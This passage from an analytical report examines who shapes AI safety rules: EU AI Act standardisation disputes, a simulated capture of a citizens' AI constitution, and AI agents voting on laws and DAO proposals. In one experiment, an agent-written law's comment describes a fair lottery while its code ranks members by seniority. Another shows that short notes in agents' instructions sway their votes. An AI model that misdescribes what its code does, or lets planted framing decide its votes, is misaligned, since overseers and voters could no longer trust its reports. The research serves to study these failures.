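Minutes that named the participants and their employers would show who had argued for what. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the minutes were secret. The Commission replied that publishing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European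 Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November she called on the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest example of an attempt to influence the content of the standards involves ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Its publishers, ISO and IEC, are the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. US technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard on quality management, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

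Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved money for companies that already followed it, and there is a general case for one worldwide standard. But the AI Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns risks to the organisation. A company could therefore have weighed harm to other people against its own opportunities and profit. The standard also covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

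Experts on JTC 21 resisted, and the committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. The safeguards therefore succeeded on substance, but the dispute delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year.

The attempt shows how a company can influence a vote by supplying the first draft. The company doesn't need a majority if the other experts are short of time and willing to start from an existing text. According to a progress table JTC 21 published in 2024, more than a third of its planned standards closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had one from a company.

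### What the faster procedure removed

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. That autumn the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, tried to speed up the work. On 30 September they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. In mid-October they also changed the procedure, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

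| Stage | Normal procedure | Exceptional procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Working groups write the text | A small group finishes the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups can comment |
| Enquiry | Twelve weeks of comments and a vote | Unchanged |
| Comments from the Enquiry | The committee decides on each before publication | Left for the next version if the vote is positive |
| Formal Vote | Eight weeks, unless the vote was positive and no technical change followed | Skipped if the first vote is positive |
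| Commission's assessment | Required for legal effect | Unchanged |

Under the normal rules, a national body that finds one serious flaw in an otherwise good draft can ask for a correction during the Enquiry and check the correction in the Formal Vote. Under the exceptional procedure, it has to vote against the whole draft or accept the flaw until the next version. ANEC and ETUC lose more, because they can't vote and depend on their comments. If a majority approves the draft, even a convincing objection from them comes too late to change the first published text.

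Several of the people involved publicly opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that committee members warned the move could undermine consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measures exceptional and temporary. It points out that the small group consists of experts who were already active and that the public can still comment during the Enquiry.

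A small drafting group is easier to capture than a large working group, but the change may matter less than it appears if only about five people did most of the writing anyway. Removing the second vote is a clearer loss, because that vote let national bodies check whether the committee had dealt with their objections.

An information sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published in 2026, and the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in draft.

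### How late standards postponed the law

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. But according to slides in a document from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, the first standards were expected in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Companies would have had to comply before the standards were available, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

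In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready before the rules applied. She denied that the Commission was backing down from the rules (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*).

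The original proposal tied when the duties would start to whether standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This would have given the standards committee unusual power, because anyone who could delay a standard could also have delayed part of the law.

The amendment that came into force in July 2026 sets calendar dates. Duties for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than before. Duties for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months (Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026 as planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines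 Extended to December 2027*).

The length of the postponement fits the official reason. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *Making digital regulation work* that companies need at least twelve months to comply with the standards. Kilian has an interest in the matter, as the head of an AI testing company and a board member of the German AI industry association. But if the estimate is right and the standards arrive at the end of 2026, a start in December 2027 leaves companies about a year. If important standards arrive much later, the same argument would support another postponement.

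### Capture or lack of capacity

One explanation for the delay is that companies slowed the standards to postpone the law. Companies had something to gain from a delay. EU banks, for example, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). TRT World cites media reports that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission to ease the rules. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that the largest companies were deliberately delaying JTC 21 because they preferred to set standards internationally.

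But late standards were at first a threat to companies, because until the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the duties were going to apply in August 2026 with or without standards. Deliberate delay would have helped only a company that expected the EU to move the date or that could cope with the uncertainty better than its smaller competitors. A simpler explanation for the pressure to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 is that companies wanted a text they already knew and found easy to follow, and the argument over it caused the lost year.

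The evidence that JTC 21 lacked the capacity to finish on time is more direct. The Council slides attribute the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who leads the working group on data and bias, asked for more contributors and marked the part on measuring bias "help welcomed". The Commission had requested the standards before the Act was final and had to amend the request in 2025. These are also the first harmonised standards meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

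Some preparations outside JTC 21's control were also late. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft only in May. Some national governments struggled to appoint authorities to enforce the Act (National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*).

Lack of capacity is therefore the better explanation for most of the delay. It doesn't rule out capture, because a shortage of people gives more influence to companies that can pay experts to attend every meeting. Too many contributions can also overload a committee without anyone intending it. Because the minutes are secret, it is hard to tell an honest technical objection from a delaying tactic.

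Whichever explanation is right, the Commission could guard against delay by preparing common specifications in advance and applying them if the committee missed its deadline. A company could then no longer gain by delaying the standard, because it would lose its influence over the text, and an overloaded committee could not hold up the law. But the Commission would need enough specialists to write good specifications itself. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, which is much less work than writing them.

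### The need for engineers

The usual reply to complaints about corporate influence is that standards need engineers, and companies employ most of the people who build and test AI systems. The Commission makes this argument in its answer to the Ombudsman, adding that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it seems reasonable for them to help write the standards. Without their help, a standard might require a test that nobody can perform or that developers could easily cheat.

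Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a strong objection to banning company experts but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure, because a Microsoft engineer could publicly name their employer, and a consultant their clients, and both could keep drafting standards.

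Standards also involve value judgements that expertise can't settle. An engineer can measure how often a hiring program wrongly rejects men and women, and estimate the cost of narrowing the gap. But the engineer has no special authority to decide whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable, and the engineer's employer has a financial interest in the answer. *Standardised bias?* describes the dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. They arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions themselves, yet consensus among people with opposing interests may be impossible.

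*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rejects the view that this arrangement privatises the protection of rights. It proposes a special procedure for standards that affect fundamental rights, which would require members of the European Parliament to take part. Engineers could still design the tests, while elected representatives would share responsibility for the limits. The representatives would need independent technical advice, or they would depend on the same company experts to explain what each limit meant.

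## A simulated attempt to capture a citizens' AI constitution

Citizens could also share responsibility for an AI safety rule by sitting on the body that decides it. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose such a body for the AI constitution of a national open-source model, with Denmark as their example. They then simulated what would happen if some of the citizens tried to sabotage it. The simulation involved no real votes or model training, so its results are evidence about the procedure's arithmetic under probabilities the researchers chose, but only weak evidence about how real citizens would behave.

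### The committee and the two attacks

The constitution would consist of separate provisions. Any citizen could propose one, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide whether to adopt it. Unlike participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input exercises, the citizens on this committee would vote on the text itself.

The committee normally labels a provision "settled" when it adopts it. If people still disagree about the provision's values after an informed discussion, the committee can label it "contested" and print a minority version beside the main one. It can also label a question "underdetermined", which leaves it open until someone deploys the model. Beltoft and colleagues argue that nobody can audit a constitution for capture if it records only the winning texts. A record that includes minority versions will at least show whether one group's position is in the minority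 in revision after revision.

The simulation has 1,000 citizens, and the researchers vary how many of them are "bad actors". The committee consists of 25 developers and 25 citizens chosen at random, and the same 50 people serve for all 100 rounds. In each round, 20 citizens propose a provision and 50 review existing ones. The committee can deal with 20 items per round, and the rest wait in a single queue in order of arrival.

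Each provision has a hidden label, harmful or harmless. An honest committee member judges it correctly 85% of the time, while a bad member votes the wrong way 95% of the time. A provision passes if at least half the committee supports it.

In the capture attack, 90% of the provisions that bad citizens propose are harmful. Honest citizens propose a harmful one by mistake 5% of the time. In the dilution attack, bad citizens propose mostly harmless provisions but file a false claim of disagreement against every provision they review. In a mixed attack, half of the bad citizens use each method.

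Beltoft and colleagues ran every setting 30 times and measured "effective alignment", the share of adopted provisions that are harmless. A run passes if its effective alignment is at least 0.9. They call the procedure robust up to the largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs (29 of 30) pass.

| Attack | Largest share of bad citizens tolerated | Median alignment if every citizen is bad |
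|---|---|---|
| Capture | 55% | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 65% | 0.18 |
| Dilution | 80% | 0.77 |

These thresholds are less precise than they look. A setting with a true pass rate of 90% has about an 18% chance of producing at least 29 passes in 30 runs.

### Twenty-two seats out of fifty

Beltoft and colleagues do not work out how many bad members it takes to swing the committee, but their probabilities are enough to calculate it. If *b* members are bad, a harmful proposal can expect 0.95*b* votes from them and 0.15(50 − *b*) mistaken votes from the honest members. It needs 25 votes, so

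0.95*b* + 0.15(50 − *b*) = 25,

which gives *b* = 21.9. Twenty-two bad members, or 44% of the committee, are therefore enough to give a harmful proposal a better than even chance. The other 28 members supply about four votes by accident. With 20 bad members the same proposal passes about 31% of the time, with 22 about 60%, and with 25 about 93%.

A run can fail well before bad members reach 22 seats. When 60% of citizens are bad and attempt capture, 56% of all proposals are harmful, so even a low pass rate can put too many of them in the constitution. With 18 bad members, each harmful proposal has only about a 12% chance of passing, but roughly 14% of the finished constitution would be harmful, which is over the limit.

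This explains why, at 60% bad citizens under capture, the median alignment was still 0.98 but the pass rate was only 0.73, with 8 of the 30 runs failing. A random draw of 25 citizens from this population contains 15 bad ones on average, and with 15 the formula gives an alignment of about 0.98. But roughly 15% of draws contain 18 or more. The simulation's failure rate was higher, at 27%, though with only 30 runs the difference could be due to chance.

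Most of the risk at this level therefore comes from one random draw, and an unlucky committee stays in office for the whole run. Redrawing the citizen seats every ten rounds would make prolonged bad luck much less likely, but it would not undo what a bad committee had already adopted, because the simulation has no procedure for repealing a provision.

### Blocking a rule by filling the queue

The dilution attack doesn't need a majority because the committee has no spare capacity. New proposals already fill its 20 places in each round, so every claim of disagreement makes the queue longer. Even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run, and only 77% of harmless proposals had been added to the constitution. The backlog grew by an average of about 4.65 items per round, so a capacity of 25 would have been roughly enough for an honest population.

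Averaged over all shares of bad citizens, the final queue was 2,737 items under dilution and 444 under capture. Clearing 2,737 items would take the committee another 137 rounds, longer than the run. Under dilution, 40% of harmless proposals made it into the constitution, compared with 67% under capture. The committee recognised 46% of genuine disagreements under dilution, compared with 83% under capture, mainly because genuine claims were stuck behind false ones.

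Someone can therefore keep a new safety provision out of the constitution by putting several hundred claims ahead of it, without persuading anyone that it is a bad idea. The 80% tolerance for dilution doesn't account for this danger, because effective alignment measures only the provisions that were adopted. A constitution with three harmless provisions about politeness and none about weapons would score a perfect 1.0.

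When every citizen is bad, alignment falls to 0.77 because of how the citizens vote, and congestion has little to do with it. All 25 citizen seats are then bad, so a harmful proposal passes about 93% of the time and a harmless one about 17%. Since 95% of proposals in a dilution attack are harmless, harmless ones still make up about 77% of what passes.

Giving claims their own queue would stop them from delaying proposals, although genuine claims would still wait behind false ones. A limit on claims per person would shorten that wait if someone checked identities. The written proposal also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, but in the simulation a person loses nothing by making a false claim.

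In June 2025, a regional air quality board in Southern California voted seven to five to reject rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them (Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). Items on its agenda usually attract a handful of comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, too few to judge the other comments, but three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name. The firm that ran the campaign sells AI tools for writing such messages but denies using them here.

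The board still voted despite the number of comments, so any effect they had came from making opposition look widespread, not from congestion. The simulation doesn't model this effect. Its committee members judge each claim with the same accuracy however many arrive at once, so a real committee might be easier to sway.

### If the developers are the interested party

The committee's ability to tolerate a population in which more than half the citizens are saboteurs depends on how the simulation was set up. Beltoft and colleagues set the share of bad developers to zero, so half of the committee is always honest.

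A simulation without reserved seats gave a much lower figure. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the system with which users of the social network X rate one another's corrections to misleading posts, called notes. They fed simulated ratings into X's published algorithm. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful ones. It normally removes people who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but at 12% the bad raters had shifted the consensus. Rating notes is a different task from adopting provisions, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast does show how much it helps to guarantee an honest half.

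Beltoft and colleagues also varied the number of developer seats. The table's middle column follows from the calculation of 22 seats, and the right-hand column gives their results for the mixed attack when at least 75% of citizens are bad.

| Developer seats | Bad citizens needed for an even chance | Median alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 of 50 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 22 of about 38 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 22 of 25 | 0.58 |
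| 75% | Impossible, with about 13 citizen seats | 1.00 |
| 100% | No citizen seats | 1.00 |

With 75% developers, the constitution is safe even if every citizen is a saboteur. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the citizens' real power. A 75% share would also let the developers capture the constitution if they were the ones with something to gain.

The arithmetic is the same whichever group the bad members come from. If all 25 developers on an evenly divided committee are bad and every citizen is honest, harmful proposals again pass about 93% of the time and harmless ones about 17%. Honest citizens rarely propose anything harmful, but alignment would still fall to about 0.77, well below the limit of 0.9. If 38 of the 50 members were bad developers, almost every harmful proposal would pass and almost no harmless one would. Capture does not require a whole group to be bad.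 Twelve bad developers and ten bad citizens also make 22, which is fewer than half of each group.

A developer counts as bad in this sense if they prefer a provision that suits them and harms other people, even without malice. One example is a provision that lets the model collect more personal data than it needs. Members who work for the same organisation are likely to share such a preference. At Anthropic, for instance, the executives who propose changes to the safety policy own large stakes in the company. Staff of a public programme in Denmark would probably have a weaker commercial motive, but they could still want to meet a deadline or please the ministry that funds them.

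An alternative rule counts the two groups separately and requires a majority in each, much as Cardano requires delegates and block producers to agree. Twenty-five dishonest developers could then get almost no harmful proposals adopted, because only about four of the 25 honest citizens would mistakenly vote for each one, and a majority takes 13. But, as with a high approval threshold, the developers could also block every harmless proposal.

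### Choosing the citizens by lot

The simulation picks citizens from the whole population by lot, a method called sortition, and everyone it picks serves. Organisers of real citizens' assemblies have to choose from a pool of volunteers, and some of those they choose drop out on or around the first day, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes.

Volunteering could greatly strengthen a determined minority. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 citizens are bad actors, and that 20% of them volunteer, compared with 5% of the honest citizens. The pool then contains 60 bad actors and 35 honest people, making it 63% bad actors. Dropouts could make this worse if bad actors are less likely to quit. If five honest members left a committee of 50 without being replaced, 20 bad members would be enough instead of 22, provided that a proposal needed votes from half the remaining members.

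People might also lie about their education or opinions to improve their chances in the lottery. Organisers want a panel that resembles the population, so volunteers from groups with few members in the pool are more likely to be selected. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) measures selection methods by how much a person can gain by lying. A method called Minimax, which keeps the highest selection chance of any volunteer as low as possible, does best on this measure.

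Quotas cannot solve the problem of bad faith, because nobody can identify the saboteurs in advance and limit them to their share of the population. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers some help with traits that have no quota, through a method that makes the choice among all acceptable panels as random as possible. On data from many real assembly lotteries, the method did well at producing panels that also met representation targets it had not been given. But even a perfectly random draw from a pool in which 63% of people are acting in bad faith will usually produce a panel with a bad-faith majority.

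### Rules that nobody can reopen

In the simulation, a fifth of newly settled provisions become "core", and nobody can review or contest them after that. The idea comes from constitutional law, where some commitments are meant to outlast a temporary majority. Core status also helps against dilution attacks, because attackers can't file claims against a core provision.

The rule protects harmful provisions too. In a constitution of 1,000 provisions with an alignment of 0.98, 20 are harmful, and about four of those will be core. Beltoft and colleagues recognise that a real procedure might allow some review of core provisions, at least of their wording. Even outside the core, though, a successful claim only adds a minority version and leaves the harmful text in place.

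Honest mistakes hardly ever become permanent in the simulation, but only because members make them independently. Fifty honest members cast an average of 7.5 votes for a harmful proposal, far short of 25. Members of a real committee hear the same experts and read the same briefing. If the briefing doesn't mention that a ban on helping with secret recordings would also affect victims of domestic violence who need evidence, most members could overlook this effect. Making the ban a core provision would then preserve the mistake.

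Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes entrenched rules that people can still amend. The setting is an office building where separate AI agents act for the electricity grid, the building's operator and its tenants. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius. The tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree if the tenants receive compensation. A higher, entrenched ceiling of 28 degrees protects occupants who have no part in the negotiation. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

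In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid's agent requests a 120-kilowatt reduction on a summer afternoon. The operator's agent offers 150, which would earn more but let the top floor warm to a predicted 27.5 degrees. A separate program checks the plan against a thermal model with a one-degree margin of error. Because the temperature could reach 28.5 degrees, which is above the limit, the program blocks the command before it reaches the cooling system. It approves a revised plan for 120 kilowatts, with a worst case of 27.9 degrees, 47 seconds after the original request.

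A mistaken ceiling could be corrected, unlike a core provision in the Danish simulation, but requiring everyone's consent gives each class of party a veto. If doctors found that 28 degrees was dangerous for older workers, the building's owner could refuse to lower the ceiling and keep earning money from the grid. Ghoroghi calls the figure a political choice, so the first people to choose it would have a lasting advantage.

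The checking program can also be wrong, for example because of a faulty sensor. Ghoroghi would therefore let an agent appeal a refusal to human auditors and receive compensation if the refusal was wrong. The system is only a proposal, and it suits a numerical limit such as a temperature better than the wording of an AI constitution.

### A ceiling that votes cannot raise

A different form of entrenchment leaves voters free to restrict an AI agent but not to expand its powers beyond a fixed limit. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, describe a mathematical model in which the people affected by an agent decide how much computing power it receives. Each verified person has a budget of tokens and can spend them either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The support on each side is

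*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²,

where each *c* is one person's contribution. This rewards the number of backers more than their wealth. Five supporters who contribute 4 tokens each produce a support of 100, while one objector who contributes 36 tokens produces only 36. The net support is 64, although the objector has spent more than the other five together. The agent may run only if net support is high enough and the supporting side also reaches a minimum by itself, which works as a quorum.

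More net support gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that outside experts certify. For example, if each point of net support were worth 10 hours of computing and the ceiling were 1,000 hours, a net support of 64 would release 640 hours. A net support of 200 would release 1,000 hours instead of 2,000. Chips would enforce the limit because they would not run without a signed licence, but this technology exists only as prototypes so far.

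Under this arrangement, if the experts set the ceiling too high, voters can still give the agent less or halt it. If they set it too low, no majority can raise it, and the useful work the agent could have done is lost until the experts change their minds. That asymmetry is probably appropriate for a safety limit. The ceiling also limits how much computing power a capable agent could gain by persuading the people who vote on its budget, a problem that Chandra and colleagues leave unsolved.

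The ceiling's protection depends on people outside the vote. A company that couldn't win enough supporters could try to influence the experts who certify the ceiling. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real authority, and they suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian. They exclude from the scheme any agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, because they think the safety limit should decide those cases and this kind of market is inappropriate.

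## AI agents as voters and lawmakers

AI agents can also vote, either on rules for a group of agents or on behalf of people in an organisation. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern, whose members write their own laws, vote on them and live with the results.

### A fishery that makes its own laws

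Five agents running on the same language model share a lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven tons of fish per round. The fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a round indefinitely, and the agents need only 35. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 tons within a few rounds, and the sustainable catch of 28 tons can feed only four agents. An agent that can't cover its needs from its catch or savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

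After each harvest the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents who exceed the limit, redistribute savings or remove a member. Software runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery and rejects it if, for example, it creates resources from nothing. The agents see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, then vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. There is no mandatory delay or veto.

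Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without lawmaking. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the number of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 21 of 40 (52.5%) to 30 of 40 (75.0%). This is weak evidence, because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). In the harshest version, lawmaking raised the number from 0 of 40 to 1 of 40.

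The agents often proposed removing members but almost always voted these proposals down. Laws whose preview named a member for removal made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. The one successful run in the harshest version passed a law that expelled four of the five members, and it counts as a success because exile is not scored as starvation. A comment in that law described a fair lottery, but the code ranked members by length of service. Tornado Cash's voters also approved a proposal whose effect differed from its description.

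Extended reasoning before each decision raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%, but every group that survived did so by removing members. A common fund of 100 tons also raised survival to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven runs where the group survived, nobody had to leave. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, survival reached only 15%, so voting was not the only obstacle.

### Exile now or exile later

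Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would apply. If the stock of fish falls below a threshold, the law cuts catches to the minimum and suspends any member who can't survive on that. With a high threshold, the law suspended a member immediately, and the preview showed which one. With a low threshold, no one would be suspended until a future crisis, and the preview showed no effect. The immediate version won 8% of the votes and the postponed one 55%.

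Two thirds of those who voted on the postponed version mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so the voters had not simply overlooked it. When Rehm showed them the full source code instead of a summary, 80% mentioned it. Approval of the postponed law fell from 74% to 35%, but approval of the immediate law also fell, from 12% to 4%, so a gap remained.

A further test separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

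| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal in a future crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Naming the victim cut approval of the postponed law from 54% to 15% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when the victim was a colleague.

Preferring postponement is partly reasonable, because a crisis that triggers the removal may never come. Agents in the main experiments enacted 66 laws with a postponed removal, and only 24 of those came from runs that later removed anyone. But the two postponed versions in the table have identical effects, and adding a line that names the victim still lowered approval by 22 points.

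Voters who judge a rule by its immediate effect are likely to miss clauses that apply only under certain conditions, which AI safety rules also contain. For example, a preview of the clause about careless rivals in Anthropic's 2025 policy would have shown no change on the day of adoption. Software could test a proposed rule in an imagined crisis and show voters the result, at least when the rule is code. Rehm did not test a fixed delay, such as a timelock, whose effect is certain but comes later.

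A simulated commons cannot show how people would vote. The eight models also voted very differently from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate law on all 60 ballots and approved the postponed one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time. None of the eight was among the strongest models available in September 2026. In the simulated fishery, everyone a law could harm had a vote, so the experiment gives no evidence about voters who can pass the harm on to outsiders.

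### A note before the vote

In another experiment, Rehm showed agents short notes before they voted on whether to remove one named member immediately. When fish were fatally scarce, agents shown no note approved their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% after a note praising sacrifice for the community, and fell to 2.5% after an instruction to put their own survival first.

Each note had several sentences, although Rehm attributes the swing to a single sentence in the abstract. The communal note also endorsed removal and promised that the community's survival would reward the sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, someone who could add a paragraph to the agents' instructions could have decided the vote.

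Procedural rules had a surprisingly strong effect on how agents voted. With no note in their instructions, agents approved the removal of a colleague half the time. Approval fell to 39.6% when a note said the colleague would not survive, and to 22.5% when the note instead required a documented violation and a prior warning, neither of which existed. This suggests that a due-process rule in voters' instructions can restrain them, as long as nobody can delete it unnoticed.

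### Amending a constitution or inheriting one

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares a constitution that agents amend by vote with one that a search program writes for them. Each constitution is a list of rules for agents in a game, and no model learns it in training.

Six agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B played three games. In the voting condition, they began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority to pass. In a second condition, the agents had a fixed constitution that a program had evolved beforehand by generating and testing variants over 30 rounds. A control group had no constitution. In every condition, an overseer removed the weakest agent every ten turns.

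The researchers scored each run by productivity and survival, with a deduction for harm, and the highest possible score was about 0.60. The evolved constitution did better in two of the three games. In a grid world where teams gathered materials for building projects, it scored 0.139 higher than the voted one and eliminated conflict. In a trading game, neither constitution made a significant difference.

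In the other game where evolution did better than voting, each agent received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so if everyone contributed everything, each got back 15. But an agent could get more by keeping its own tokens and still taking a share of what the others contributed. The evolved constitution told agents to contribute all ten and to use a token to punish anyone who didn't. It scored 0.472, against 0.376 for the voted constitutions.

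The researchers then changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that agents who contributed ten tokens each got back only 7.5. The evolved constitution still required full contributions and scored 0.477. The voting agents, who knew the new multiplier, scored 0.536, and even the agents without a constitution did better than those with the evolved one. This supports letting a group amend its rules when conditions change, although the evolved constitution might have caught up if the researchers had rerun the search for the new conditions.

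In 30 runs, the voting agents never proposed that members should pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Their evidence is weaker than it first appears, because only ten of the 30 runs used the game with a punishment option, and all used the same model. The agents did write a 5% penalty for low contributions into one constitution, but left compliance voluntary. In Rehm's fishery, which used other models, agents readily proposed exile but then rejected it.

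### Event Horizon's seven million votes

Some human organisations have already let AI agents cast real votes. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a DAO whose token is ARB. In September 2024 the DAO delegated 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year to a pool run by the company Event Horizon. The pool was meant to give people with few tokens a say. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, delegates held 320 million ARB in March 2025. The pool's 7 million were about 2% of that and made it the DAO's 19th-largest delegate.

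In 2025 Event Horizon moved all voting in the pool to AI agents. Users describe their wishes in a chat, and their agent votes on every proposal until they change the instructions. They can also order it to vote a particular way. The company argued that ordinary holders want influence but won't read dozens of forum comments and join hours of video calls for each proposal. It reported that turnout rose from about 30 voters to more than 100.

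The increase is hard to interpret. The earlier vote had involved fake accounts, so its 30 voters may not have been 30 different people, and the later figure counts agents rather than people. SEEDGov, another Arbitrum delegate, pointed out that Event Horizon had 187 active agents although only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents.

Many members objected that the DAO had approved a plan to involve more people and had never approved voting by AI. One wrote in the forum discussion of the change that nobody could tell how the agents made decisions or where to find their voting record. The same member acknowledged that Event Horizon had not harmed the DAO in nearly a year.

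L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave members three choices: leave the delegation at 7 million ARB, reduce it to 100,000 or end it. L2BEAT, which had voted for the original plan, considered 100,000 enough for a meaningful experiment but too little to swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal. The reduction won, and the key holders began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update.

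Event Horizon's own pool also backed the reduction, with 189 of 218 votes. It is unclear from the count whether the agents accurately represented their users' doubts or followed the company's public position.

The DAO could correct the change because it owned the tokens and could take them back. It also noticed the change because Event Horizon announced it. An ordinary delegate who privately began following a language model's voting recommendations would be much harder to detect.

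Some members hesitated to withdraw the votes because the DAO was struggling to reach its quorum. Agents that vote every time would meet the quorum, but a quorum filled by automated votes gives little protection when nobody has read the proposal.

### Predicting the winner

Event Horizon claims that 1,000 agents who represent their users with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people who vote for themselves with perfect accuracy. It does not report how accurate its own agents were.

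*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an AI agent would have chosen the winning option in 3,383 past proposals at eight DAOs, including Arbitrum. The agent, which ran on the small model gpt-4o-mini, read the proposal, the forum discussion, the votes so far, similar past proposals and market data, then chose an option and explained why. It matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters. Without the current discussion and votes, it still matched the outcome 91.7% of the time.

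Most of these votes were easy to predict. On average, the winning option had 94% of the voting power, so a program that always backed the likely winner would also have done well. In the 156 votes where the winning option had no more than 60%, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. In the 118 contested votes with two main options, it matched 58.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than tossing a coin.

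The study also compared the agent's choices with later movements in token prices. Prices rose after 46% to 52% of the yes-or-no decisions the agent endorsed, about the same as for the decisions the DAOs made. This gives little reason to think the agent chose better than the voters.

Hiding harmful clauses in realistic proposals and counting how many an agent catches would test its votes on AI safety rules better than checking whether it predicts the winner. If most proposals are harmless and pass easily, an agent can have an excellent record of predictions and still approve the rare proposal that removes an important limit. Agents might do well at catching harmful clauses, since they can read every line of every proposal and most people don't.

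### A thousand agents with the same mistake

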